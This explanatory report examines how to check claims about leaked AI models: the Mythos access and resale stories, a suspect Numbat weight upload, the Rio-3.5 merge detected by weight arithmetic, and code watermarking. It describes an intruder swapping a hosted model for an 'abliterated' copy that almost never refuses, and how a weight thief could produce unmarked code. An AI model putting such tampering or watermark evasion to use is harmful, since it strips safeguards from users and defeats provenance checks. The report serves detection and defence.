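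Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The group could have used Mythos for two weeks without touching those systems, so this statement does not deny the claim. Anthropic could probably settle the question from its own records, since it or its contractor was running the model the group used. VKTR reported in late April that the company was still investigating, and no result seems to have become public since.

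The claim is probably true, given the demonstration and the lack of a denial, but some of the details that were added to it have less support. The two weeks in the headline of Yellow's *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* are the time between the group's first use and Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic may have noticed earlier. Botcrawl also warned readers not to confuse the Bloomberg story with screenshots circulating online that supposedly showed Anthropic's internal systems. Neither outside reporting nor a response from Anthropic supported the screenshots.

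### Mythos for sale

The weakest of these claims came in June from TestingCatalog (2026), a site that tracks unreleased AI products. It reported that the name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" had appeared on 3 June in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their use of Claude. It suggested that Oceanus was the next model in the Mythos line and that outside testers already had access.

Cyber Security News (2026) went further, describing an unidentified person who was allegedly reselling access through a proxy service in China for $16 per million input tokens. It added that Anthropic had "reportedly" paused the testing, but named no source for the sale or the pause. Its headline stated that the distribution "is compromised", without "allegedly".

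Some of the story's claims are better supported than others. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's customers were using Mythos 5 by 12 June, when a US government order led the company to suspend it, so a new Mythos model had probably been in testing. It is less certain that Oceanus was that model. The resale claim has the least support. VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no statement from Anthropic confirming the resale or the pause, and none seems to have followed.

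Even a buyer's honest testimony would not have settled the matter, because resellers often lie about which model they supply. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a test by CISPA, a German research centre, of a proxy service that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. The model it supplied answered 37 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* lists the same kind of substitution among the ways Claude resellers keep prices low. The alleged Oceanus seller charged extra, which may have made the offer look more genuine, but a swindler can also charge a high price.

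Some people posted pictures and designs that they said Oceanus had made. TestingCatalog considered them much better than what existing models produce but noted that "nothing has been independently confirmed". The posters did not show how many attempts each picture took, so a good one might have come from an older model after many tries.

### The whistleblower who wasn't

Leaked documents need to be checked as carefully as leaked models. In January 2026, a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer said a food delivery company secretly gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse pay to those who seemed to need the work most. The post received 86,000 upvotes. *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how a Platformer reporter asked the poster for proof and received an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential" and a photo of an Uber Eats employee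 badge.

The document initially fooled the reporter. It had charts, diagrams and formulas, and looked like the AI papers the reporter was used to reading. Its length alone would once have made it credible, because few people would spend days forging a document just to trick a journalist, but a model can now write one in minutes.

Several checks exposed the hoax. The reporter asked Gemini whether Google's AI had made the badge, and Gemini detected SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google deliberately puts in its images. This was far better evidence than a chatbot's opinion of a file's style, such as the one Microsoft's analysts got about their phishing file. A missing watermark would have meant little, since a forger could have used another company's tool. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company then read the document and found that it did not resemble real internal papers, which usually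 report one experiment and do not set out plans to evade regulators.

The document was also suspiciously convenient, since it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones that had nothing to do with the score. Kaspersky's analysts were similarly suspicious of the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, which matched North Korean malware too perfectly. The supposed whistleblower could not suggest any colleagues to talk to and said "bye" when the reporter asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile.

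The Mythos draft was as sensational as the fake, so readers couldn't have told which was real by how plausible it sounded. Fortune, however, knew where the draft had come from and hadn't relied on an anonymous person to get it. When a stranger sends a leaked paper, a journalist can ask for something that a model cannot generate, such as a colleague who will vouch for it or a file still on the company's website.

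### Why a denial or silence is weak evidence

Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the Reddit post was about them. As far as anyone knows, they were telling the truth, but a company that did score its drivers' desperation would probably have denied it too. The denials were therefore much weaker evidence than the watermark.

A company's silence is even harder to interpret. In March, Anthropic did not immediately reply when CNBC asked about its Mythos model, although it had already confirmed the model's existence to Fortune. In April, it did not immediately reply to Fortune about a report on which it had given Bloomberg a statement. A company may ignore a question because its lawyers are cautious, because it doesn't yet know the answer, or because it receives too many rumours to respond to them all.

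In an invented example, companies confirm 30 per cent of true leak claims, deny 20 per cent and ignore 50 per cent. They deny 30 per cent of false claims and ignore 70 per cent. A claim that started with an even chance of being true would still have about a 42 per cent chance after silence and a 40 per cent chance after a denial. A confirmation would be close to conclusive, because no company in this example confirms a false claim.

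A company that denies a leak on the first day might also be honestly mistaken. In July 2026, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether an intruder had reached its data, without realising that the intruder was OpenAI's own models.

Careful wording can also keep a company's statement from settling a claim. When Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "not a security breach", it meant that no intruder had broken in, but the code was still public. "No evidence of impact on our core systems" leaves open whether other systems were affected or an impact went undetected. A more useful denial would be specific enough for someone else to test. For example, Mistral could have denied that miqu was its model and let an independent expert check the files for its watermark.

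Even when a company appears to confirm a leak, readers need to check whether the statement is real and what it covers. They could not tell from the fake blog post in April whether the company had written it. Mensch acknowledged an old model, and Anthropic confirmed that Mythos existed without endorsing the whole draft.

Harrow's investigators could ask the maker of the unreleased model whether its weights had leaked. A reply of "we have seen no evidence of this", or no reply, would barely change the odds that they had. The investigators would learn more by asking the forum poster for the files.

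## How can a file or service be shown to be a particular model?

If the forum poster in the invented Harrow Freight case handed over several terabytes of files, the investigators would need to know whether the files held the unreleased model's weights. Outsiders faced nearly the same problem around 1 November 2026, when an anonymous user uploaded files to Hugging Face and called them Anthropic's next model.

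### The Numbat upload

In *numbat*, burner22 said the files were a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion weights, stored in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes, and its training had reached step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million. burner22 also supplied a configuration file, a program for running the model and the end of a training log, but would not explain how they got any of it.

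burner22 did give reasons to believe the claim. The name "numbat" appears in the Claude Code source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March, in a comment about deleting some text once numbat launched. That leak exposed no weights, as Fortune noted, and anyone could read the comment afterwards, so a hoaxer could have found the name as easily as a thief. burner22 also argued that the model's design was what people would expect of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. But two of its main components, Gated DeltaNet and Multi-head Latent Attention, were already in open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and anyone can list them in a configuration file.

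The other reasons were that the numbers in the files followed the rules of their format and that the file sizes and counts all agreed. One count seemed not to match at first, because Hugging Face displayed the model's size as 6.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), less than half of what burner22 had claimed.

### Does the size add up?

The gap has an innocent explanation, which depends on how the files store numbers. burner22 said the weights were in NVFP4, a compact format from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each weight takes 4 bits, and NVIDIA explains that every block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which restores the block's numbers to roughly their original size. That makes 4 + 8/16, or 4.5 bits per weight, the figure given in NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. A byte is 8 bits, so each weight takes 0.5625 bytes, and

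7.72 trillion bytes / 0.5625 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights

This fits the claim of about 14 trillion. Software usually packs two 4-bit weights into each byte, so 13.7 trillion weights fill about 6.9 trillion bytes before the scaling factors. If Hugging Face counted each byte as one parameter, it would display a number close to 6.8 trillion. The site labels the model "8-bit precision" and lists no 4-bit numbers among its contents, which suggests that it counted this way.

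The scaling factors complicate this. Another uploader, tsfrm, explains in *vacuum-16t* that Hugging Face counts the entries in every tensor (a block of numbers) listed in the headers at the start of the files, which would include the scaling factors. If each takes one byte, there are about 0.9 trillion of them, and the site should have displayed about 7.7 trillion. At least three explanations could account for the 6.8 trillion figure.

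| Possible explanation | Weights in the whole model |
|---|---|
| The site leaves out the scaling factors | About 13.5 trillion |
| The site counted before all the files had arrived | About 13.7 trillion |
| The scaling factors take two bytes each, and a few weights are not compressed | About 12 trillion |

The second is possible because burner22 told readers that files were still uploading. If the third is right, burner22 overstated the size by about 2 trillion weights. Anyone could check which is right by reading the 772 headers, a tiny download compared with the weights.

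The mismatch is therefore not a sign of forgery. A forger who chose the number of weights would automatically get the right file size, so the good fit between 14 trillion weights and 7.72 terabytes isn't evidence that the file is authentic.

### Valid files that contain nothing

Two uploads to Hugging Face show that consistent files prove little. *vacuum-16t* has 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. tsfrm made it to mock companies that boast about the size of their models. Its files take up 8.25 terabytes, more than Numbat's, and pass the format's checks. tsfrm needed to upload less than a megabyte because the site stores identical blocks of data only once. The later *leviathan-19t* has 19 trillion parameters, also all zero, and takes up 9.5 terabytes.

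Numbat's files presumably contain more than zeros, since burner22 described how the weights and their scaling factors fitted together. But a converter would produce that fit from any numbers. A forger could generate random numbers, convert them to NVFP4 and truthfully report that every block decoded correctly. Random data doesn't compress, so fully random files would mean uploading all 7.72 terabytes, which takes about 17 hours at one gigabit per second. The forger could upload less by repeating one random block many times, as tsfrm did with zeros, but the repetition would be easy to spot.

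Some details of burner22's story are right but easy to work out. They wrote that it took about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights, which is 91 gigabytes per chip, a little less than the 96 that each one has. Other details are odd. burner22 wrote that Anthropic's evaluation team converted checkpoints to NVFP4 to test them on those chips, but NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format, and NVIDIA's guide says that it needs Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA's own chips. Engineers could unpack the numbers on other chips with extra software, but NVFP4 would be a strange choice.

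### Was Numbat ever trained?

Researchers don't seem to have published any analysis of whether Numbat's numbers came from training or from a random-number generator. There are several ways to test this, and some need only one or two of the files.

Training leaves patterns in the weights. If a matrix (a table of weights) contains independent random numbers, its variation is spread across directions in a predictable way. In trained matrices, a few directions usually account for far more than their share. A language model also has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and after training, words with related meanings tend to have similar rows. burner22 supplied the vocabulary, so an analyst who found the right file could check whether "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "volcano".

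The best test is to run the model on ordinary text and measure how well it predicts the next token. Numbat's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so a model that guesses at random needs 17 bits of information to identify each one, while a good language model needs only a few. The test doesn't require 85 chips, because one powerful computer could load the model's layers in turn and pass the text through each. Numbat supposedly has 114 layers of about 68 gigabytes each, so reading all the files at five gigabytes per second would take under half an hour.

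If the model predicted text well, someone must have trained it, but not necessarily Anthropic. A forger could have filled the files with weights from open-weight models, so analysts would have to compare Numbat with those. If it matched none of them and was better than all of them, it would be hard to explain except as a leak from a leading AI company. Analysts would probably need that company's help to identify it as the source.

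burner22 also made Numbat harder to test by saying that it had received no training after the initial stage, in which a model learns to continue text. Such a model would not behave like Claude or know its own name. This is true of real checkpoints, but it also gives a forger an excuse for any answer that doesn't sound like Claude.

### What Anthropic has said and done

Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face appears to have commented on Numbat by name. The closest thing to a statement is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that, according to the essay, the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents"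 or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

Read literally, this explains only why Anthropic delayed the training and doesn't deny that anyone stole a checkpoint. Writing it after a real theft would still have been reckless, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month and investors could sue over a misleading statement about its most valuable asset.

Anthropic has apparently not tried to have Numbat taken down, which is better evidence that it is a fake. Within about a day of the Claude Code leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a legal notice demanding the removal of copies. The Numbat page was still online roughly a month after the upload and showed 5,846 downloads in the previous month. A company that acts so quickly over a program's code would be unlikely to leave an unreleased model on a public website. Numbat is therefore very probably a fake, although nobody has shown this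 from the files.

### Running a stranger's code

The real targets of a fake model may be the people who download it. Numbat's weights are in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and a description of them, so opening these files shouldn't run any code. Some older formats for weights can run code as soon as a program opens them. But burner22 also supplied two Python files that define the model, and suggested loading it with the setting "trust_remote_code", which lets those files run on the user's computer, where they could steal passwords or install malware.

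There is no public evidence that burner22's code is harmful, and many honest developers ask users to turn on the same setting because their models have unusual designs. But asking users to turn it on is also a good way for an attacker to reach people with powerful computers and access to AI companies' systems. Anyone testing Numbat could avoid this risk by writing their own loading code, or reduce it by reading burner22's code first and running it on a machine with no internet connection and nothing worth stealing.

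### Matching a file exactly

If a suspect file has the same hash as a file the model's maker has published, the two are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes is the most precise way to identify a model, but also the easiest to defeat, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

A hash mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match. Compressing a model, converting it to another format or splitting it into different files changes every hash but leaves essentially the same model. The "miqu" model leaked in 2024 was a compressed copy, so its hash would not have matched the original's even though it was a genuine leak.

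Outsiders also need a reference hash, which they lack for a model its maker has never released. Anthropic could test Numbat by converting its own checkpoint from the same training step, if there was one, and comparing the weights. It could then announce the result without publishing anything secret.

### How Rio-3.5's weights revealed its parents

Comparing weights can reveal where a model came from even after someone has altered it. In June 2026 the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open-weight model called Rio-3.5-Open-397B. The city's computing company, IplanRIO, said it had developed the model by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Nex-AGI, an AI lab in Shanghai, noticed that Rio's model resembled its own Nex-N2-Pro, which was also trained from Qwen3.5. Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) stated that Rio's weights were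 roughly 60 per cent Nex and 40 per cent Qwen.

Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights one by one, which takes far less computing power than training. Nex-AGI's claim was that, for every weight,

Rio = α × Nex + (1 − α) × Qwen

where α is Nex's share of the mixture. It would not have been enough to show that Rio and Nex were similar, because both would inherit most of their weights from Qwen. Subtracting Qwen from both sides removes what they inherited:

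Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen)

The left side is everything IplanRIO changed, and the bracket on the right is everything Nex-AGI changed. If Rio is a mixture, the two sets of changes should point in the same direction in every part of the model, and one should be a fixed fraction of the other. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, lists Nex-AGI's results. A value of 1 in the last column would be a perfect match.

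| Part of the model | Nex's share (α) | How closely the changes line up |
|---|---|---|
| Expert sub-networks | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Final layer, which scores the next token | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention layers | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention layers | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

The last column would be close to 0 for two unrelated sets of changes to millions of weights. Two teams that gave Qwen similar training might change it in somewhat similar ways, so the comparison needs a control. Nex-AGI wrote that other models developed from Qwen could not be explained as mixtures in this way.

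The match is extremely strong but not exact. If the last column is cosine similarity, Rio's changes have a component in some other direction that is 12 to 18 per cent of their total size. Either rounding during the merge or a little extra training could explain this, so Nex-AGI's statement that it found no evidence of any training by IplanRIO does not prove there was none.

AkitaOnRails did not repeat the analysis and pointed out that it came from an interested party. But all three sets of weights were public, so anyone with enough storage could have checked it, and Nex-AGI would have been foolish to invent the numbers. IplanRIO soon confirmed the main point on the model's page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. It replaced the description with an admission that the model was a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, followed by training on a stronger model's output. It also apologised and said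 it had uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the final one. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) also reported that the city had admitted an error.

AkitaOnRails doubted that the upload was a mistake, partly because the correction came about an hour after the accusation. The doubt is reasonable, but outsiders can't test IplanRIO's explanation without the final version, which it promised to upload. Both original models' licences allow merging, so the complaint was mostly about missing credit.

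Performance tests could not have exposed the merge. According to IplanRIO's own figures, Rio beat Qwen on several benchmarks and lost on a few. Either IplanRIO's own training or mixing in a better model could have produced those results.

The weight comparison worked because Nex-AGI had the weights of the suspect model and both of its parent models, and all three had the same design. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for Numbat, because Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Outsiders could expose Numbat as a fake by showing that it came from an open-weight model, but they could not show that it came from Claude.

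### Asking a model its name

The city's online service gave Rio a hidden instruction that began by identifying the model as Rio. Nex-AGI also tested the model without this instruction, asking it 120 questions about its identity. The model gave its name as Nex in 95 answers and never as Rio.

The same weights therefore produced different names depending on an instruction that ordinary users can't see. Whoever runs a service can make a model give any name they like, including the name of a more expensive model. A model can also learn the wrong name by accident, because developers often train models on other models' answers, and some of those answers mention the name of the model that wrote them. The sentence "I am Claude" in a transcript on an attacker's server is therefore weak evidence that the attacker used Claude.

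The name a model gives itself is better evidence of its origin when the operator had a reason to hide that name. IplanRIO had no motive to make its model say it was Nex, and Nex-AGI reported that the answers repeated its organisation's background story word for word. But IplanRIO could have produced the same answers without copying any weights, by training its model on text generated by Nex, and only the weight comparison ruled that out.

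### The swap at Prime Intellect

Customers of an online AI service can't inspect its model's weights, so they have to judge the model by its answers. An incident in November 2026 showed how easily the wrong test can miss a change. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI models, says in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) that an intruder replaced the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its service with an "abliterated" copy, meaning one altered so that it rarely refuses a request. The copy remained in use for 53 hours and 11 minutes.

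The intruder had used altered weights that were already public and left the rest of the setup alone. Prime Intellect later tested those weights on two benchmarks, one with difficult science questions and one with tasks that require tools, and found that performance was unaffected. It also tested them on three sets of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

| Set of harmful requests | Number of requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the replacement |
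|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer who had sent three requests from JailbreakBench could have noticed the change. The original model answers about 2 per cent of such requests, so the chance that it would answer all three is about eight in a million. The replacement would answer all three about 97 per cent of the time. A test of ability would have been almost useless, even if the replacement had been slightly worse. If the original got 80 per cent of science questions right and the replacement 78 per cent (invented numbers), either score could easily vary by five points through luck on a 200-question test, which would hide the difference.

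Refusals happened to be the right thing to measure in this case. But an intruder who wanted to harm one customer might install a model that behaves normally except when it writes code for that customer, and neither kind of test would be likely to catch it.

The swap became public because a customer posted an email about it. Faisal (2026) reported in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to services like Prime Intellect's, had sent the email to affected customers. OpenRouter said the attacker had administrative access. Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended. In it, the company did not disclose how the intruder got in, how many requests the altered model had answered or how it had discovered the change.

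In a subheading, Faisal called the swap invisible to "every capability test", but Prime Intellect had reported only two such tests. The company could have run a much better check by comparing the hashes of the files on its computers with those of the files DeepSeek had published. The intruder's weights would have failed this check immediately, unless the intruder had also tampered with it.

The case also gives investigators a reason to be cautious about a service's logs, which normally record the name of the model that a customer requested. If a criminal had used this service on 9 November and received answers from the altered copy, the log would probably still have listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An investigator might then have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's model had failed to refuse.

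### Fingerprints in a model's answers

A model fingerprint is a measurable property of a model's weights or answers that helps distinguish it from other models. To look for one in the answers, an analyst can send the same questions many times to the suspect service and to a copy known to be genuine, then compare the two sets of answers. The questions are repeated because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Anyone can run a genuine copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model such as Claude, the analyst has to use the maker's own service. CISPA did this when it exposed a proxy service that falsely claimed to provide Gemini 2.5.

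A test of this kind needs a threshold for deciding that a difference is too large to be due to chance. If the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and a customer runs it every hour, a genuine model will set off about eight alarms a week. The customer can lower the false-alarm rate but will miss more small changes. A real difference doesn't prove fraud, since a host may have compressed the model to save money or updated its software.

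Researchers can also train a classifier to identify the model from its answers, as they can with code. These classifiers make too many mistakes on unfamiliar material for a single result to prove that a service runs a particular model. However, an analyst who can ask the service hundreds of questions has far more evidence than one who has a single file.

Developers can make identification easier by planting a fingerprint, for example by training a model to answer a meaningless secret phrase with a particular string of random words. Other models would be unlikely to give that reply, so false matches would be extremely rare. Missed matches are more likely, because later training can weaken or erase the response. Some learned behaviours seem to be durable, since the Rio model still called itself Nex in 79 per cent of its answers after IplanRIO had mixed in 40 per cent Qwen.

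A secret phrase becomes much less useful once the developer reveals it, because forgers can then train their own models to give the same reply. The developer could give the phrase and the reply to a neutral expert before releasing the model. If files or a suspicious service turned up later, the expert could run the test and announce the result without publishing the phrase. Harrow's investigators could ask the maker of the unreleased model whether it had planted such a phrase, and have an expert test the forum poster's files for it.

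## What would tie an attack to a leaked model?

Even if an expert proved that the forum poster's files held the unreleased model, the investigators in the invented Harrow Freight case would still have to show that the attackers used it. Of the six claims about Harrow, the attackers' use of the model is the hardest to prove. After an access leak, the maker may still have logs to search, but only the attackers have records of what a stolen copy does.

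The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people can run copies of open-weight models "on private systems beyond monitoring". The same is true of stolen weights. The model's developer may have records of the theft, such as an odd login or an unexplained transfer of several terabytes, but none of how the model is used afterward.

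The table ranks the possible evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence that the attack used leaked weights | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Genuine model files on the attackers' machine, with records of requests that match the victim's logs | Very little, short of elaborate forgery |
| Genuine model files on the attackers' machine, without such records | The attackers had the model but used something else in this attack |
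| A mark that the maker built into the model's output | The attackers reached the model through an account |
| Statistical resemblance between the attack code and the model's code | A related model, or one trained on its answers |
| The argument that no other model could have done it | Skilled people, another private model, or the same model without a leak |

For the first two rows, investigators need the attackers' machine, which they rarely get, and the model maker's help in checking the files. The machine's hardware is also a clue. If burner22's figures for Numbat were typical of a leading model, attackers would have to buy or rent about 85 specialised chips just to hold the weights. If investigators found that Harrow's attackers owned only one ordinary server, they could nearly rule out a model of that size, though not a smaller one like miqu.

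### How a mark in code works

A watermark for code is a pattern that the maker deliberately puts into a model's output and can later detect with a secret key. According to *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025), the current approach began with a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to mark some of the vocabulary as favoured, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can detect the pattern by counting the favoured tokens in a suspect file.

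Suppose that half of the vocabulary is favoured each time and that a script has 400 tokens. Unmarked code should contain about 200 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

A count of 260 is 6 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in about one in a billion scripts. If editing removed the pattern from half of the tokens, the count would drop to about 230, or 3 standard deviations above the average. About one unmarked script in 740 would score at least that high, so an investigator who checked thousands of scripts at that threshold would get several false matches.

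Code is harder to watermark than prose because the model often has little choice about what to write. For example, it has to close an open bracket and keep using the same name for a variable. The model has the most freedom in comments, which is probably why *CODE ACROSTIC* found that deleting them greatly weakened two leading watermarking methods, SWEET and EWD. Bisztray and colleagues' classifiers also relied heavily on comments, so removing them from a script destroys much of the evidence from both watermarks and classifiers.

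Some methods mark the structure of the code instead. A programmer can often write the same step in two equivalent ways, and the choice between them can carry one bit of a hidden message. *CLASP* (2025) uses equivalent changes of this kind. *SynMark* (2026) hides eight bits in the choice of tokens, which allows 256 different messages, so a maker could in principle identify not only the model but also which partner's copy wrote the code. SynMark is meant to keep a record of origin in the code when the logs are unavailable, as they are after a weight leak.

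### How well marks survive editing

Programmers who reuse code often rename variables, change the layout and reorganise functions, even when they aren't trying to hide where it came from. Recent studies suggest that the better watermarks survive renaming fairly well. RoSeMary, the method in *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025), kept a score above 0.93 when half of the variable names had changed. Two older methods lost 0.07 and 0.21. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random marked program above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.93 is good, but the detector still ranks about 7 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, which is too many for an accusation that rests on one script.

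Rewriting by another AI model does more damage to the marks. *RoCoMark* (November 2026) found that existing methods remained vulnerable to it, and attributed this to a lack of training on realistic rewrites. *CLASP* reported that its marks stayed highly recoverable after GPT-4o had rewritten the code. Both findings may be right, since the methods and tests differ. But each study introduces a new method and reports that it beats the older ones, so the claims of robustness would be more convincing from researchers with no method of their own.

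The tests also tend to assume an attacker with less access than someone who has the leaked weights. The RoSeMary study assumed that the attacker had only the marked code and could not interfere with how the model produced it, but someone who has stolen the weights can. If the maker's software adds the mark while the model is choosing tokens, a thief who runs the weights with ordinary software will get unmarked code without editing anything.

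A watermark trained into a model's weights would still be there if the weights were stolen. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model during training when its code passed a compiler's checks and when a secret verifier could recognise the watermark. The model learned to write watermarked code without special software. But the training puts the change into a small set of extra weights, so if the maker stored these separately, a thief might get only the unmarked model. A thief could also train the model further, which can weaken behaviour trained in this way. Javidnia and colleagues reported that the watermark strongly resisted changes to the code, which is a different problem from resisting further training of the model.

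If only a few organisations had access to the unreleased model, a mark in Harrow's script would still narrow the suspects to those organisations and anyone who had stolen from them. It would not show that the weights had leaked, because an intruder using a partner's account would also get marked code. To make the case for a leak, the maker would have to search its own and its partners' logs, find that they were complete and contained no matching session, and then argue that a stolen copy was the best remaining explanation. An unmarked script would show very little, for the reasons above.

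### Resemblance without a mark

Models also leave unintended patterns in their output, and the maker can test for them better than outsiders can. It can run the suspect script through the unreleased model and compare the token probabilities with those from other models, much as Xu and colleagues did to separate AI code from human code. The test would be much more precise if investigators had also recovered the attackers' prompt, because the maker could check whether the model tends to produce a script like that in response.

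The result only separates the model from the others in the comparison. The script might be almost as probable under an earlier version of the model, or under a competitor's model trained on its answers. Given the distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet reported, a script that resembles Claude's work may come from a model that imitates Claude, so the resemblance is only a lead.

### "No other model could have done it"

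The weakest kind of evidence is the argument that the attack was too advanced for any public model and only one private model is good enough, so that model's weights must have leaked. This is also the easiest kind to offer, because it needs no files, marks or logs.

Both steps are doubtful. A skilled team might do the work without AI or with a public model's help, and governments and other AI companies have private models too. Even if the attack used the model in question, the attackers may have had access to it without having the weights, as a group reportedly did with Mythos in April 2026. Or the model's maker may have been running it, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in.

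Investigators also need to know what other models can do, which is hard to measure. The best-known attempt concerned Mythos.

### AISLE's test of smaller models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several old software flaws that the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, then tested whether small, cheap models could spot the same ones. AISLE's founder, Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

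The models had a much easier task than Mythos, which had worked from a whole codebase. AISLE gave them the one function that contained the flaw, explained its context, and asked for an assessment. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* made this its main objection. Fort had stated the limitation, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. He added that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way. A reader who commented on Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, replied that AISLE had not tested that step, which is the most difficult one.

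A second test weakened the headline result more. After a user on X pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, AISLE ran both versions through its models several times. All of them found the flaw in the original. On the repaired version, the six models that AISLE tested three times were wrong in 12 of 18 runs, and three of them were wrong every time. When a model calls both versions vulnerable, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no information about whether the flaw is there. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time on both.

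So many false alarms would severely hamper a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags two thirds of the sound ones, as in these runs. It would flag nearly 6,700 sound functions along with the flawed one, and an expert or a better model would have to sort through them.

The models' results differed more on the harder tests. On a subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. AISLE also asked the models how to fit the FreeBSD attack code into a space less than a third of its size. Mythos had done this by splitting the code across 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution, though some produced others that AISLE did not test.

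AISLE's record on real software is better evidence for its argument. Fort wrote that the company had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, since mid-2025, so most or all of that work came before Mythos. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a popular data transfer tool. Fort made the same distinction in the comments on the essay, accusing its author of confusing "toy experiments" with AISLE's actual results. Outsiders can check these results because the software's maintainers credit whoever reported each flaw. AISLE, which has a product to sell, relies on those public credits in its later comparison with Mythos. Its system also used models from several companies, including Anthropic, and had support from expert staff, so its results do not show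 what a small open-weight model can do alone.

The press sometimes made the evidence look broader than it was. Newport listed a statement by Hugging Face's chief executive and Fort's experiment as separate findings, but the statement repeated AISLE's words. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that two studies had reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had shown, but reproducing an analysis of a flaw that someone else has already located is very different from finding the flaw.

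Even in April 2026, the discovery of an old, obscure flaw was poor evidence that someone had used Mythos. The way an exploit worked might have been better evidence, since Fort thought that was where Mythos differed from other models. But that evidence also loses its value as public models improve.

### The argument expires

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by 6-7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

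| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | By October 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, so small differences mean little. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. The networks had no defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-run company.

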